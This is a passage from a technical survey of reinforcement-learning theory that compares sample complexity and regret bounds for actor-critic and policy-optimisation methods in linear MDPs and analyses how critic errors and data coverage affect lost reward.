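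Tan and colleagues doubt the ε⁻³ rate. The policies that share a batch depend on it through as many as H/ε critics, and if the bonus had to cover all of them, each batch would have to be larger by about the same factor, which would bring the rate back to ε⁻⁴. Liu and colleagues' tabular critic avoids this by splitting each batch into H parts and using part h only for step h. The value function at step h + 1, including its policy, then depends on earlier batches and on parts h + 1 to H, but not on part h. Part h is therefore fresh data for the regression at step h, however many updates share the batch. The same split works for a linear critic, though it then uses only one transition from each episode.

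### Keeping old data but updating rarely

Zhong and Zhang keep every transition and limit the number of critics instead. Their algorithm, OPPO+, updates the critic and the policy only once every B episodes, so the policy contains at most K/B critics and β falls to order dH√(K/B).

Larger batches slow the actor down. Each update now determines the policy for B episodes, so a loss that the actor would have suffered once is repeated B times. Summing the one-step inequality over K/B updates and multiplying by B bounds the actor term by

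(HB log A)/η + ηH³K/2,

which is H²√(2BK log A) at the best η. The critic's part shrinks with B while the actor's part grows, and the choice B = √(d³K) makes both of order d^(3/4) H² K^(3/4). For d = 4 and a million episodes, that means 125 updates, one every 8,000 episodes.

The bonus also goes out of date during a batch, because it uses the matrix Λ from the batch's first episode. By a determinant argument like the one behind the elliptical potential lemma, the old bonus can exceed twice the current one in only about d log K batches at each step. Assuming the maximum loss in all of these batches adds d^(5/2) H² √K to the regret bound.

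OPPO+ also handles adversarial rewards with full information. It evaluates the policy with the average reward function of the previous batch. If it used only the rewards of each batch's first episode, an adversary could set those to zero and choose the rest freely, and the learner would see only zeros. The policy is therefore always one batch behind the rewards, which adds at most ηH³K to the regret because neighbouring policies differ little.

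For fixed rewards, the regret bound gives an ε-optimal policy after d³H⁸/ε⁴ + d⁵H⁴/ε² episodes. Tan and colleagues' comparison table lists this method's regret as √K, but Zhong and Zhang's theorem gives K^(3/4), which matches the ε⁻⁴ term in their sample complexity.

### Keeping the sum of critics compact

The K^(3/4) rate comes from treating every critic separately. If the critics stay bounded without clipping and their bonuses share one matrix for long stretches, a few parameters can describe their sum, and the learner can update in every episode.

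Sherman and colleagues (2024) used this idea to prove the first √K regret bound for policy optimisation in linear MDPs. As Cassel and Rosenberg describe the method, the learner starts with a warm-up phase of order √K episodes, in which it explores and ignores reward. This phase finds a set of states where the bonuses are at most about 1, and which any policy leaves with probability at most of order 1/√K. The learner then sets the critic to zero outside this set, and the estimates inside it stay bounded without clipping.

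Cassel and Rosenberg report a regret of order √(H⁷d⁴K) for this method, with the leading term coming from the warm-up. The warm-up handles each step of the episode separately, so it uses only one of every H transitions. It also relies on an estimator that is hard to compute, and the practical approximation adds a factor of √d. Because the warm-up ignores rewards, it can also waste a lot of exploration. For example, the first action might lead to one of two branches, one with a reward of 1 at each of the first H/2 steps and the other with no reward during those steps. The rewarding branch is at least as good whatever happens later, but the warm-up has to explore both to the end.

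Cassel and Rosenberg replace the warm-up with what they call feature contraction. They multiply each feature vector by

ρ_h(s, a) = σ(log K − β_w √(φ(s, a)ᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ(s, a))), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)),

where β_w is a constant that sets how quickly the factor falls. For K = 10,000, log K is 9.2. If the uncertainty term β_w √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) is 5, the factor is 0.985 and the feature hardly changes. At 9.2 it is one half, and at 15 it is 0.003. The bonus computed from the contracted features therefore remains bounded even where the data are very thin, and so does the critic.

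Contracting an unfamiliar action's feature is optimistic in itself because the paper works with losses, which for rewards in [0, 1] can be read as one minus the reward. A contracted action behaves as if the episode ended with probability 1 − ρ and no further loss followed, which amounts to full reward at every remaining step. The algorithm also adds an ordinary elliptical bonus to cover the regression error.

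The algorithm keeps the contraction factors and the bonus matrix fixed until the determinant of some Λ_h has doubled. It then recomputes them and resets the policy to uniform. Between resets, the sum of critics needs only one weight vector, one matrix and a count, so log N is of order d² however many episodes have passed. There are about dH log K resets. With high probability the regret is, up to logarithms in K,

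√(H⁴d³K) + √(H⁵dK log A).

The first term comes from the critic, and the second from the actor's frequent restarts. Cassel and Rosenberg's introduction gives only the first, but the second is larger whenever H log A exceeds d². The result holds for fixed rewards with bandit feedback and for adversarial rewards with full information. The bound is a factor of √(Hd) above the lower bound of √(H³d²K).

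Contraction loses less than the warm-up because its loss depends on a squared norm, φᵀΛ⁻¹φ. The share it removes, 1 − ρ, is at most 2β_w² φᵀΛ⁻¹φ + 2/K, and by the elliptical potential lemma these terms add up to order log K along the learner's path. The warm-up's truncation loses about 1/√K in each episode, or √K in total. The logarithmic bound doesn't apply to the comparator, whose states may be poorly covered, so Cassel and Rosenberg measure regret against the comparator's value in the contracted problem. This regret is an upper bound on the true one because contraction can only make a policy look better.

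### Rare critic updates aimed at the optimal values

Feature contraction depends on the linear model. Tan and colleagues seek √K regret with a general class F of critics, such as neural networks or decision trees, for which the sum of critics usually has no compact form.

Updating the critic rarely reduces log N even if the actor updates in every episode, since log N counts only critic updates. But this fails if the critic estimates the value of the current policy, because a frozen critic's estimate can become too low once the policy improves, as happened with the out-of-date critic in the x/y problem. The learner then either loses optimism and suffers linear regret, or refits the critic so often that the updates are no longer rare.

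The NORA algorithm instead trains its critic to estimate the optimal values. The critic's regression target is r + max_{a′} Q̂(s′, a′), as in Q-learning. The actor's policy does not appear in this target, so the bonus no longer has to account for it. The estimates also stay optimistic when the policy changes, because the maximum over actions is at least the average under any policy.

This adds a term to the regret for the difference between the greedy actions on which the critic is based and the actions the actor takes. In the x/y problem, this term was the 0.25 that the uniform learner kept losing. While the critic is frozen, its greedy policy is fixed, and the exponentiated-gradient updates move the actor towards that policy in every state. A new critic may have different greedy actions, to which the actor by then gives almost no probability. NORA therefore resets the actor to uniform at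 each critic update, which limits the divergence from the new greedy policy to log A.

With U resets, the actor's two terms add up to about (2UH log A)/η + ηH³K, so U must be small. NORA refits its critic only when the current critic's squared regression error on all the data exceeds that of the best fit by a set margin at some step. The number of times this can happen depends on the problem's Bellman eluder dimension.

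The Bellman eluder dimension at accuracy ε₀ is the length of the longest sequence of state-action pairs, all at the same step h, that meets the following condition for some fixed ε′ ≥ ε₀. For each pair in the sequence, some critic in the class has a Bellman error larger than ε′ in absolute value at that pair, while the squares of the same critic's errors at all earlier pairs sum to at most ε′². Other versions use distributions over state-action pairs instead of single pairs. Tan and colleagues take ε₀ = 1/√K.

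In the tabular case, a critic that is accurate at some state-action pairs can still be wrong at any other pair, but each pair can count as a surprise only once, so the dimension is SA. In a linear MDP, Bellman errors are linear in the features. Suppose the earlier features are (1, 0) and (0, 1), with errors a and b whose squares sum to at most ε′². The error at (0.6, 0.8) is 0.6a + 0.8b, which is at most ε′ in absolute value by Cauchy-Schwarz, so this third pair does not count as a surprise. In general, the dimension is about d, up to logarithmic factors.

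Writing d for the Bellman eluder dimension and N_F for the covering number of the critic class together with its Bellman targets, the critic changes about dH log K times, and the regret is of order

√(dH⁵K log A) + √(dH⁴K log N_F),

up to logarithms in K. This corresponds to (dH⁵ log A + dH⁴ log N_F)/ε² episodes. The bound requires the class to contain the optimal action values and an auxiliary class to contain every Bellman target. In rare problems d itself grows like √K, and the regret bound is then no better than K^(3/4).

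The worst drawback is computation. NORA has no formula for its bonus. At each state and action, it has to search the whole function class for the largest value among the functions that fit the data nearly as well as the best one. When Tan and colleagues ran the method on a linear problem, they used elliptical bonuses instead.

### Replacing the sum with an explicit policy

All these methods define the policy through past critics, whereas practical actor-critic code trains a policy with its own parameters. Lin and colleagues show that this also solves the covering problem. Their actor is log-linear:

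π_h(a | s) ∝ exp(x(s, a) · θ_h),

where x(s, a) is a known vector of d_x policy features, which may differ from the features φ of the MDP. The exponents are called logits. An exact exponentiated-gradient update would change the logit x · θ_h^k to x · θ_h^k + ηQ̂_h^k, but the result may not be log-linear. Lin and colleagues therefore choose θ_h^{k+1} by least squares, to match the new logits as closely as possible:

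minimise Σ_{(s,a)∈C} ρ_C(s, a) [x(s, a) · (θ − θ_h^k) − ηQ̂_h^k(s, a)]².

The coreset C is a small set of state-action pairs with weights ρ_C that sum to one. It must cover every direction in the policy features so that a small error on C guarantees a small error everywhere. Let G = Σ_C ρ_C x xᵀ, and let χ be the largest value of √(xᵀG⁻¹x) over all state-action pairs. A classical theorem in experimental design guarantees a coreset with χ = √d_x and at most d_x(d_x + 1)/2 pairs, or 5,050 for d_x = 100. A standard algorithm finds one with χ ≤ √(2d_x) and little more than order d_x pairs.

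The learner can build the coreset from the policy features alone before training. It only evaluates the critic's formula at the pairs in the coreset and never has to visit them, so exploration is still necessary.

Imperfect matching adds an error to the actor's bound. Write π^{k+1/2} for the exact update and π^{k+1} for its log-linear approximation. In the telescoping sum, each update now leaves behind KL(π⋆ ‖ π^{k+1}) − KL(π⋆ ‖ π^{k+1/2}). If ε_max is the largest possible value of this difference over all states, steps and comparators, the actor term is at most

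H²√(2K log A) + Kε_proj, with ε_proj = Hε_max/η.

The 1/η looks dangerous, because η shrinks as K grows. But the old logits are already linear in the features, so the regression only has to fit ηQ̂, and its error shrinks with η as well. Suppose the policy features can fit every critic to within b at every state and action, and the least-squares problem is solved exactly. Lin and colleagues' lemma then gives

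ε_proj ≤ 2(1 + χ)Hb.

This requirement is demanding, because with H = 10, d_x = 100 and χ = 10, even a misfit of b = 0.01 allows a loss of 2.2 per episode out of a possible 10. The critic is a clipped maximum of several linear functions, so the policy features generally have to be richer than φ to fit it well. Stopping the least-squares solver early adds an error that grows as 1/η, but each gradient step reduces this error by a constant factor.

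Lin and colleagues prove one theorem for fresh data and one for reused data, both with the Langevin critic from the previous section. On-policy, the learner collects a new batch for each update, and needs

d⁴H⁸/ε⁴ episodes

to find a policy within order ε + ε_proj of the best. The current policy is again fixed before its batch arrives, so the proof only has to cover the critics. Off-policy, the learner plays one episode per update and keeps all its data. The proof now has to cover the policies too, but a log-linear policy has d_x parameters at each step, however many updates produced it. The log covering number is of order d² + d_x, where d² comes from about d noisy critics with d weights each. The sample complexity is

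(d⁴ + d²d_x)H⁴/ε² episodes,

again for a policy within order ε + ε_proj. If ε_proj does not shrink, the regret grows linearly at that rate, and more data will not help.

An explicit policy can also reduce the computation needed to choose actions. Without one, a learner with clipped critics has to evaluate every stored critic for every action in every state it meets. Lin and colleagues put the computation per episode at order d²HA/ε² for the method of Liu and colleagues, d³HA for the warm-up method, d²HA for feature contraction and d_xHA for their own. With ε = 0.1, storing critics takes a hundred times as much computation as feature contraction. The advantage of an explicit policy over contraction is less certain, because it disappears once d_x reaches d², and a small projection error may well require that many features.

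The final guarantee is for a policy drawn at random from all those played. The learner can draw the episode number before training and save only that episode's parameters, so it does not need to store every θ^k.

### The rates compared

The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, except log A where it appears beside other terms. The sample complexities for the warm-up and feature contraction follow from their regret bounds by the C²/ε² rule in the first section.

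| Method | Model | Episodes for an ε-optimal policy | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh batches (Liu and colleagues) | Linear MDP; L replaces d² and the H factors in other models | d²/ε⁴, or d²/ε³ with reuse within a batch, apart from factors of H | Not stated |
| Batched updates (Zhong and Zhang) | Linear MDP | d³H⁸/ε⁴ + d⁵H⁴/ε² | d^(3/4) H² K^(3/4) + d^(5/2) H² √K |
| Warm-up (Sherman and colleagues, as reported by Cassel and Rosenberg) | Linear MDP | d⁴H⁷/ε² | √(d⁴H⁷K) |
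| Feature contraction (Cassel and Rosenberg) | Linear MDP | (d³H⁴ + dH⁵ log A)/ε² | √(d³H⁴K) + √(dH⁵K log A) |
| Rare updates and resets (Tan and colleagues) | General critics, Bellman eluder dimension d | (dH⁵ log A + dH⁴ log N_F)/ε² | √(dH⁵K log A) + √(dH⁴K log N_F) |
| Explicit policy, fresh data (Lin and colleagues) | Linear MDP, log-linear policy | d⁴H⁸/ε⁴, to reach ε + ε_proj | Not stated per episode |
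| Explicit policy, reused data (Lin and colleagues) | Linear MDP, log-linear policy | (d⁴ + d²d_x)H⁴/ε², to reach ε + ε_proj | H²√((d⁴ + d²d_x)K) + Kε_proj |

The powers of d and H matter as much as the power of ε. With d = 10, H = 20, A = 4 and ε = 1 (5 per cent of the largest possible return), feature contraction needs about 200 million episodes, and the explicit policy with reused data and d_x = 100 needs about 3.2 billion. The warm-up method has the optimal dependence on ε but still needs about 13 trillion, about half the 26 trillion for batched updates. Rare updates with a linear critic class, for which log N_F is about d, need about 60 million, but only if the learner can carry out the search over critics. These figures leave out constants, which could easily reverse the order of the two smallest but are unlikely to reverse a several-thousandfold gap.

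## How errors in the critic become lost reward

A bonus keeps the critic's Bellman errors at or below zero. Most actor-critic code and several well-known analyses instead use plain regression to fit the critic, so the errors can have either sign. The reward lost to these errors depends on whether they persist from episode to episode and on how well the training data cover the comparator's states.

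### Isolating the error

If the learner fits its critic directly to observed returns, the natural measure of accuracy is the total error,

e_h^k(s, a) = Q_h^{π^k}(s, a) − Q̂_h^k(s, a),

rather than the Bellman error. Adding and subtracting the critic's values in the performance difference lemma gives

V_1^{π⋆}(s_1) − V_1^{π^k}(s_1)
= Σ_h E_{π⋆}[⟨Q̂_h^k(s_h, ·), π⋆_h(· | s_h) − π_h^k(· | s_h)⟩] (actor term)
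+ Σ_h E_{π⋆}[⟨e_h^k(s_h, ·), π⋆_h(· | s_h) − π_h^k(· | s_h)⟩] (error term).

The actor term is the same as before. The error term weights the critic's error by the difference between the two policies' action probabilities and averages the result over the comparator's states rather than the learner's.

In the x/y problem, the critic assigns b at x a value of 0.2 instead of 0, and therefore assigns L a value of 0.6 instead of 0.5. The comparator always plays L and a, and the learner plays each action half the time, so the probability differences are +1/2 for L and −1/2 for b. The error of −0.1 for L contributes −0.05, and the error of −0.2 for b contributes +0.10. Adding the actor term of 0.50 again gives a total of 0.55. Total errors are correct in this identity, although using them in place of Bellman errors in the earlier identity gave a wrong answer.

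### Errors that cancel across actions

Both policies' action probabilities sum to one, so their differences sum to zero. Adding the same constant to the value of every action in a state therefore changes neither term. It doesn't change the exponentiated-gradient update either, so only errors in the relative values of actions reduce reward.

The cancellation holds only within one state and step. A critic fitted to Bellman targets uses its own estimates for the next step. If those estimates are 0.3 too high for both actions at y, the critic's value for R at the start of x/y rises from 0.4 to 0.7, and R looks better than L, which is worth 0.5. A critic fitted to complete returns does not carry the shift back this way.

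### Noise averages out and bias does not

Suppose the critic's error is a fixed bias plus noise that has mean zero given the past. If the learner chooses π^k before it collects the data for Q̂^k, the noise contributes a mean-zero amount to the error term in each episode, and the sum grows only as √K. Over 10,000 episodes, noise that shifts the error term by up to 1 per episode typically adds up to at most about 100, while a bias that adds 0.1 per episode adds up to 1,000. This argument can fail when data is reused, for the reason given in the previous section.

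A proof that bounds each critic's error separately does not use this averaging. *POLITEX* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and colleagues, 2019) analyses the exponentiated-gradient update in a single unbroken run of T steps. The learner keeps each policy for a phase of m steps and then estimates its action values, with an error of order 1/√m. The absolute errors add up to regret of order T/√m. As with batched updates, longer phases make the actor update less often, which adds regret of order √(mT). Phases of length √T balance the two terms and give regret of order T^(3/4).

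Lazić, Yin and colleagues (2021), in *Improved Regret Bound and Experience Replay in Regularized Policy Iteration*, bound the error of the average of all the critics instead. This error is of order 1/√T even with short phases, so it adds only order √T to the regret. They also tighten the bound on how far the observed rewards can be from their long-run averages, and the regret bound falls to order √T under nearly the same assumptions. For a million steps, leaving out constants and logarithms, it drops from about 32,000 to 1,000.

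In the queueing experiments of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues, a method that used only the latest critic did as well as POLITEX at the best step size. It did worse at larger step sizes, where the policy is greedier, which suggests it was more sensitive to errors in the value estimates.

Linear critics are easy to average if they aren't clipped. For neural networks, Lazić and colleagues train one network on stored returns from all past policies, which they call a heuristic. With a table instead of a network, this method would weight each policy's value by how often that policy took the action, whereas the theorem concerns the plain average. Over 20 runs per task, the network gave the best average reward after 30 minutes of training on a pole-balancing task and the second best after 200 minutes on a ball-in-cup task.

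### A bound from the worst error

Suppose that no error exceeds ε in absolute value. The absolute differences between two probability distributions sum to at most 2, so the error term is at most 2ε at each step and 2Hε per episode. Adding the actor's bound,

Reg(K) ≤ H²√(2K log A) + 2HKε.

With H = 10 and ε = 0.05, the critic's errors reduce reward by at most 1 per episode, out of a possible 10. The loss can come very close to this bound. Suppose one action gives a reward of 0.599 at every step and another gives 0.5, and the critic undervalues the first by 0.05 and overvalues the second by 0.05. The critic then ranks the worse action higher by 0.001, so the actor eventually settles on it and loses 0.99 per episode.

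In a discounted problem, the bound becomes 2ε/(1−γ). *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* reports that the standard guarantees for approximate value and policy iteration are of order ε/(1−γ)². At γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, the first bound is 1 and the second, ignoring constants, is 5. *Scalable Policy-Based RL Algorithms for POMDPs* (2025) uses the worst-case argument for problems where the learner cannot observe the full state. It groups histories into "superstates", runs exponential weights on them, and bounds the expected value of the critic's largest error in each round.

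The ε in these bounds must bound the critic's total error, which can be much larger than its Bellman error. The total error at a state and action is the Bellman error there plus the expected sum of the Bellman errors over the rest of the episode. If each Bellman error is at most 0.05, the total error at the first of ten steps can reach 0.5, and the argument above bounds the loss by 5.5. The earlier decomposition into Bellman errors bounds it by 1, so it is the better choice when the critic's Bellman error is known.

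The same caution applies to a critic computed from an estimated model. Suppose the model's rewards are off by at most ζ, and the absolute errors in the next-state probabilities sum to at most ζ for every state and action. *Approximate Planning* shows that every policy's value in the model is then within ζ/(1−γ)² of its true value. A policy that is optimal in the model therefore loses at most 2ζ/(1−γ)² in the real environment. Treating ζ/(1−γ)² as an arbitrary critic error ε would give a bound of 2ζ/(1−γ)³, which is ten times as large at γ = 0.9.

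### A bound from the mean squared error

Regression controls the average squared error, but not the largest error. With unlimited training data, the learner's critic would be the best fit on the training distribution. The transfer error ε_bias is that critic's mean squared error on the comparator's states, with actions chosen uniformly.

Let d⋆ be the comparator's discounted occupancy. Writing the error term as a difference of two averages,

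E_{s∼d⋆}⟨e(s, ·), π⋆(· | s) − π^k(· | s)⟩ ≤ √(E_{s∼d⋆, a∼π⋆}[e²]) + √(E_{s∼d⋆, a∼π^k}[e²]),

because the size of an average is at most the root of the average square. No policy gives an action a probability above 1, which is A times its uniform probability, so each mean square on the right is at most A·ε_bias. Multiplying by the 1/(1−γ) in the discounted lemma gives a loss of at most

2√(A ε_bias)/(1−γ).

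For A = 4, ε_bias = 0.0001 and γ = 0.9, this is 2 × 0.02 × 10 = 0.4, out of a possible 10. (In the proof of this result in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, the first line omits the factor 1/(1−γ) on the error term, but the theorem includes it.)

A mean squared error allows the critic to be badly wrong in rare states. If every action's value is off by 1 in states that make up a ten-thousandth of the comparator's occupancy, and exact elsewhere, then ε_bias is 0.0001 and the bound is 0.4. The worst-case bound is 20, which is uninformative. The true loss from these errors is at most 0.002. The 0.4 bound is larger because the square root overstates the effect of errors concentrated in a few states. The theorem of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues gives 0.002 here because it uses the mean absolute error on the comparator's states, under both the comparator's and the learner's actions.

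The factor √A disappears if the learner fits advantages instead of action values. It first subtracts the average feature vector under its current policy from each feature vector. The true advantage and its estimate then both average to zero over the learner's actions, so only the comparator's actions contribute to the error. The loss is at most √ε_bias/(1−γ), where ε_bias is now the mean squared error under the comparator's actions. For ε_bias = 0.0001 and γ = 0.9, this is 0.1. But the subtracted averages change with the policy, so the condition on the training data depends on every policy the learner passes through.

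### What more data can fix

The critic's error has a statistical part, which comes from having too few samples, and an approximation part, which comes from the critic's limited form.

Suppose a critic cannot distinguish two states, u and z. Action a is worth 1 at u and 0 at z, and action b is worth 0 at u and 1 at z. If 99 per cent of the training data come from u, with both actions equally common, the best fit values a at 0.99 and b at 0.01 in both states. Its mean squared error on the training states is

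0.99 × 0.01² + 0.01 × 0.99² = 0.0099.

For a comparator that visits only z, the transfer error is 0.99² = 0.98. More data from the same distribution would not change either number.

*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* keeps the two parts separate in its main result on approximate critics. The policy is log-linear in the features φ(s, a), whose length is at most 1. At each iteration, the learner fits weights w^k of length at most W to the action values of its current policy and adds ηw^k to the policy's parameters. It can start episodes from a distribution ν over state-action pairs. The excess risk ε_stat is the extra squared error, on the training distribution, of the fitted weights compared with the best ones. With a suitable η, the best of K policies has an expected gap to the comparator of at most

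(W/(1−γ))√(2 log A/K) + √(4Aκ ε_stat/(1−γ)³) + 2√(A ε_bias)/(1−γ).

The first term is the actor's, the second is statistical, and the third is the transfer bound from above. The number κ measures coverage and is defined below. (It has nothing to do with the bonus scale κ in contextual bandits.)

For A = 4, γ = 0.9, W = 10, K = 10,000 and κ = 2, with ε_stat and ε_bias both 0.0001, the optimisation, statistical and bias terms are 1.7, 1.8 and 0.4. The statistical term is larger than the bias term, even though the two squared errors are equal, because it has a higher power of 1/(1−γ) and the factor κ.

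Getting ε_stat down to 0.0001 may take an enormous amount of data. With N stochastic gradient steps per iteration, the algorithm is guaranteed to keep ε_stat below 2W(W + 1/(1−γ))/√N, which reaches 0.0001 only at N = 16 trillion. Solving the least-squares problem directly would reduce ε_stat to order d/N, under further conditions on the features. Halving the statistical term would then take four times as many samples instead of sixteen.

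### When the training data come from the wrong states

Three coefficients describe how well the training data cover the states that matter.

The distribution mismatch coefficient, D_∞, is the largest ratio of the comparator's occupancy to the training distribution's. It converts training error into transfer error. For any pair, the comparator's probability is at most D_∞ times the training probability, so the comparator's mean squared error is at most D_∞ times the error in training. In the example with u and z, the ratio is 100, which gives a limit of 0.99 when the true transfer error is 0.98. If D_∞ compares the comparator with the starting distribution ν, as in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, another factor appears. A policy's discounted occupancy is at least 1−γ times ν, so

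ε_bias ≤ D_∞ ε_approx/(1−γ),

where ε_approx is the best fit's error on the training distribution. With ε_approx = 0.0001, D_∞ = 100, A = 4 and γ = 0.9, the loss bound is 12.6, more than the 10 available.

Concentrability, C_∞, replaces the comparator with whichever policy makes this ratio largest, including policies that change over time, so it is at least as large as D_∞. Requiring C_∞ to be finite restricts the environment, because no policy may concentrate on states that are rare in the training distribution. For example, if a policy can reach any one of S states with certainty at some step, the ratio at that step is S even when the data are spread evenly over those states.

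The relative condition number κ compares features instead of states. With Σ_ν = E_ν[φφᵀ], and Σ_⋆ the same average over the comparator's states and uniform actions,

κ = max over w of (wᵀ Σ_⋆ w)/(wᵀ Σ_ν w).

Suppose half the training pairs have features (1, 0) and half have (0, 1), and every pair that matters for the comparator has features (0.6, 0.8). The comparator's pairs never occur in training, so D_∞ is infinite. But data in the two training directions determine a linear critic everywhere. Σ_ν is half the identity matrix, so κ is only 2.

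To see how κ enters the statistical term, let w_⋆^k be the weights that minimise the squared error on the training distribution. Any other weights w^k then have an excess risk of at least the training average of (φ · (w^k − w_⋆^k))². Averaging over the comparator's states instead multiplies this quantity by at most κ/(1−γ), so the mean squared difference between the fitted critic and the best one on those states is at most κ/(1−γ) times the excess risk. The same steps as for ε_bias then give the term in the theorem.

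With one feature per state-action pair, κ equals D_∞. In other linear problems κ can be much smaller, and there is always a ν with at most d² pairs for which κ ≤ d. The learner can construct this ν from the features alone, but it must be able to start an episode at any of the chosen pairs, as in a simulator. If every episode starts at s_1, the features available there may miss some of the comparator's directions, and κ is then infinite.

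*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* compares the resulting guarantees for two actions, omitting constants, as follows. Here ε_1 is a mean absolute error on the training distribution and ε_∞ is the largest error anywhere.

| Method | Loss due to the critic's errors | Coverage coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate value or policy iteration | ε_∞/(1−γ)² | None, but the error must be small everywhere |
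| Approximate policy iteration, average error | C_∞ ε_1/(1−γ)² | Concentrability |
| Conservative policy iteration | D_∞ ε_1/(1−γ)² | Distribution mismatch |
| Natural policy gradient | √((κ ε_stat + D_∞ ε_approx)/(1−γ)³) | κ for statistical error, D_∞ for approximation error |

In the last row, more data can remove the κ term but not the D_∞ term. In a linear MDP with the right features, ε_approx is zero, so only the κ term remains.

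With exact action values, natural policy gradient needs no coverage, unlike ordinary projected gradient ascent. For 10 states, 4 actions, a discount factor of 0.9 and a mismatch coefficient of 10, projected gradient ascent is guaranteed to come within 1 of the best value after about 230 billion iterations, and natural policy gradient after 200.

None of these analyses solves the exploration problem of the twenty-press lock. The uniform policy reaches the last press in the live state with probability 2^-19 and the best policy reaches it with probability 1, so the ratio of the best policy's probability to the uniform policy's is 524,288.

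### Assuming that every policy explores

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues present POLITEX's lack of a concentrability coefficient as an advantage, since such coefficients come from the contraction arguments used for older methods. With linear critics, however, their theorem needs two other assumptions. Under every policy, the influence of the starting state must decay exponentially at a common rate, and the smallest eigenvalue of the feature matrix E[φφᵀ] must be at least σ > 0.

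The second assumption plays much the same role as a coverage coefficient. The regret bound contains a factor of 1/σ³, which the summary rate of √d · T^(3/4) omits. If no feature vector is longer than 1, the d eigenvalues sum to at most 1, so σ is at most 1/d and the factor is at least d³. In the tabular case, with one feature per state-action pair, a deterministic policy never tries the other actions, so σ is zero and the assumption fails. Lazić and colleagues make the same kind of assumption for their √T result and acknowledge that it avoids the need for exploration.

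*Exploration-Enhanced POLITEX* (2019) needs the features to be well spread under only one exploratory policy, which the user must supply. In each cycle of about T^(1/5) steps, the learner follows this policy for log T steps and the policy it wants to evaluate for the rest. The exploratory steps alone can reduce total reward by up to T^(4/5) log T.

### Dropping the coverage assumption

Some recent analyses need no coverage coefficient. The 2026 result of Attias and colleagues for contextual bandits, described earlier, is one example, but it applies only to one-step episodes. For longer episodes, Lin and colleagues assume neither a bounded mismatch ratio nor good coverage in the collected data. They argue that a bounded ratio already implies that the initial states cover the state space well, and they list a 2025 paper by Asad and colleagues among those that still rely on a bounded ratio.

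The proof uses optimism in place of coverage. It requires the linear MDP model to be correct and the actor's projection error to be small in every state.

Optimistic methods can be less tolerant of a wrong model than methods with good coverage. Agarwal and colleagues note that earlier optimistic policy optimisation allows only modelling errors that are small everywhere. PC-PG, which builds its own coverage, only needs the error to be small on average when it merges similar states into one. Its loss from merging is of order 1/(1−γ)³ times the average merging error, taken over the states the comparator policy visits, with the worst action in each. If merging causes an error of 0.5 in a ten-thousandth of those states and none elsewhere, the average is 0.00005, and at γ = 0.9 the loss is of order 0.05.

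## Getting coverage from earlier policies or stored data

A learner that starts every episode at s_1 can still train its critic on a wide range of states if it keeps policies that reach them. PC-PG (policy cover-policy gradient) collects such policies as it learns. A learner can also get coverage from data recorded earlier.

### One round of PC-PG

Agarwal and colleagues study a discounted problem with d features φ(s, a). PC-PG starts from the uniform policy and works in rounds. By round n it has saved n + 1 policies, called the cover, and it then does the following:

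1. Estimate the feature covariance of the newest policy, which is the average of φφᵀ over the states and actions it visits. Add up these matrices for all saved policies, plus the identity, to get Λ.
2. Call a state-action pair unknown if φᵀΛ⁻¹φ is at least a threshold β, and give it a bonus of 1/(1−γ), the largest total reward in the original problem. Other pairs get no bonus. A state is known if all its actions are.
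3. Start a new policy that is uniform in known states and, in unknown states, uniform over the actions with a bonus.
4. Repeat T times: collect M returns, fit the critic to them, and apply the exponentiated-gradient update in the known states only.
5. Add the best of these T policies to the cover.

To collect a return, the learner picks a saved policy at random and follows it from s_1, stopping with probability 1−γ at each step. The state-action pair where it stops is a draw from the cover's average occupancy. From there, the learner switches to the policy in training and adds up its rewards and bonuses.

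Suppose one of ten saved policies reliably reaches the tenth press of the twenty-press lock, where the state includes the press number. A tenth of the rollouts begin with that policy, so the critic keeps getting data from around the tenth press even if the policy being trained gets the first press wrong.

If each state-action pair has its own feature, φᵀΛ⁻¹φ equals 1/(1 + n), where n is the pair's occupancy summed over the saved policies. With β = 0.01, a pair gets the full bonus while n is at most 99 and no bonus above that.

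The critic regresses on the return minus the bonus at the starting state-action pair, then adds that bonus back. In a linear MDP, the rest of the optimistic value is linear in φ, whatever bonuses come later. The starting bonus jumps from 0 to 1/(1−γ) at the threshold, which a linear function generally can't fit.

### Why unknown states drop out of the bound

The proof adds an imaginary action to every unknown state, which keeps the agent there and gives a reward of 1 per step forever. A comparator that takes this action on reaching an unknown state gets at least as much reward as the real comparator. The learner's policy takes a bonus action there and receives 1/(1−γ) at once, so the imaginary action has no positive advantage over it. By the performance difference lemma, only known states can add to the gap between this modified comparator and the learner, and in those states the critic has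 enough data.

The bonuses are not real reward, so the proof must also bound how often the learner collects them. If a new policy's occupancy of unknown pairs is p, adding that policy to the cover raises the potential log det Λ by at least βp/2. The potential grows by at most d log(N + 1) over N rounds, so these occupancies sum to at most 2d log(N + 1)/β. The same argument works for infinitely many features if d log(N + 1) is replaced by the information gain, which is the largest possible growth in log det Λ.

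With high probability, the best policy in the cover is within

4ε + 2√(A ε_bias)/(1−γ)

of any chosen comparator, where ε_bias is the transfer error from the previous section. (The main text of the paper has √(2Aε_bias) in place of 2√(Aε_bias), but the proof gives the larger value.) The bias term is the same as for natural policy gradient. The condition number κ has disappeared, because the learner no longer needs a well-spread starting distribution.

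The transfer error here concerns values that include the bonuses, and the assumption must hold at every update of every round. The error is zero in a linear MDP. In other problems, a user can't calculate it before the run because it depends on the policies the learner finds.

### Merging states

State aggregation gives one shared value to each group of similar state-action pairs. Let ε_z be the largest disagreement between two members of group z, either in reward or in the summed absolute differences between their next-state probabilities. Standard results for optimistic methods and Q-learning allow a loss of max_z ε_z/(1−γ)². The previous section gave the order of PC-PG's loss, and the full bound that Agarwal and colleagues prove is

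ε + 2 E_{s∼d⋆}[max_a ε_{z(s,a)}]/(1−γ)³,

where d⋆ is the comparator's occupancy.

Suppose a delivery robot merges floor tiles into zones, with γ = 0.9. In the main hall, all tiles in a zone behave identically. One storeroom zone mixes ordinary tiles with tiles where the robot gets stuck, so its ε_z is 2, the largest possible value. The best route has a ten-thousandth of its occupancy in that zone, so the average error is 0.0002. PC-PG's loss from merging is then at most 0.4, out of a possible 10. The worst-case bound is 200, which is uninformative because it exceeds the largest possible loss.

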